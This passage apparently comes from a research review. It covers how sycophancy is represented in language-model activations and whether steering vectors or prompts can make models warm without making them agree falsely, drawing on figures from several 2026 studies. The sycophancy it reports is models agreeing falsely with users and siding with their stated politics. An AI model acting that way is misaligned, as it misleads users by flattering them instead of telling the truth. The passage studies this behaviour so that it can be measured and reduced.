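Whether false agreement is one thing or several may depend on the model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions were represented by nearly the same direction in Gemma 3 12B but by different directions in Llama 3.1 8B.

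Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, proposed three motives for agreeing: warmth, a wish for approval and fear of conflict. They prompted Gemma 2 9B to act from each motive in 948 situations. The replies were hard to tell apart, but software could identify the motive perfectly from the model's activations. It was still 96.7% accurate when the situation, rather than a persona prompt, suggested the motive, although it may have been recognising the wording of the situations. The three motives also shared one dominant direction in the activations. This is consistent with a general tendency to agree that varies slightly by motive.

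Sycophancy is harder to separate from warmth than from praise. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, tried to make Llama 2 7B warm without making it sycophantic. The table shows how often the model preferred the sycophantic or the warm option in two-choice questions.

| Steering | Sycophantic choices | Warm choices |
|---|---|---|
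| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| More warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| Both, with ordinary vectors | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Both, with the overlap removed | 51.5% | 42.0% |

Reducing sycophancy also removed more than half of the model's warmth. The researchers then adjusted the two vectors so that moving the model along one no longer moved it along the other, as when (4, 0) replaced (4, 1) in the two-number example. This recovered some of the warmth, but it was still well below its original level.

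The training examples may be part of the problem. AI models wrote the examples of warmth, and few were warm without also being sycophantic, so a vector derived from them may not separate the two traits. The model also dates from 2023, and newer models given a carefully written prompt have combined warmth with much less sycophancy.

### From a separate direction to a prompted mode

If researchers found a direction that changed only tone, an engineer could use it to build a style-only mode. A mode created with a system prompt might still change much more, because the prompt's effect need not be confined to one direction.

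Prompts seem to work differently from a single vector. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compared several steering methods at the level of coherence that prompting achieves. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding a constant vector calculated as the difference between averages produced a trait score of 30.2, while the best method designed to mimic a prompt reached 76.5. A better constant vector reached 51.1, so the choice of vector explains only part of the gap.

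Steering vectors that point in different directions can still affect the same behaviour. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered models with role vectors that accompanied the assistant axis, such as those for sceptic and judge. According to a summary in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), vectors for doubting characters reduced sycophancy 68–98% as much as a vector built for that purpose, although their directions were largely unrelated to it. A tone vector could likewise have a direction unrelated to agreement and still change how often the model agrees.

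In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a steering vector overlapped almost equally with the patterns for true and false agreement, yet at one strength it cut false agreement to 9% and left agreement with well-established facts at 72%. Researchers therefore have to check the model's replies as well as how much the vectors overlap.

Changing a model's emotional intensity can affect how often it agrees with users, not only its tone. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), a model sided with the user's stated politics 78% of the time. Steering its activations toward calm reduced this to 61%, and steering them toward excitement raised it to 84%. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) changed the warmth of a small Qwen model by adjusting a single internal number. This sometimes changed the model's conduct as well, making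 it engage less with the user's task.

A direct test would first compare a model's average activations on the same questions with and without a friendly prompt. In the two-number example, the prompt might move the average from (2, 3) to (5, 4), a shift of 3 in cheerfulness and 1 in agreement. Researchers could then subtract the agreement shift, (0, 1), while the model answers users who are sometimes wrong, and compare its replies with the no-persona baseline. If the replies stayed cheerful and the extra errors disappeared, the prompt had been changing agreement as well as tone, and the subtraction had separated the two. Anyone could try this on an open model, but only OpenAI has the access to try it on ChatGPT's Friendly preset.
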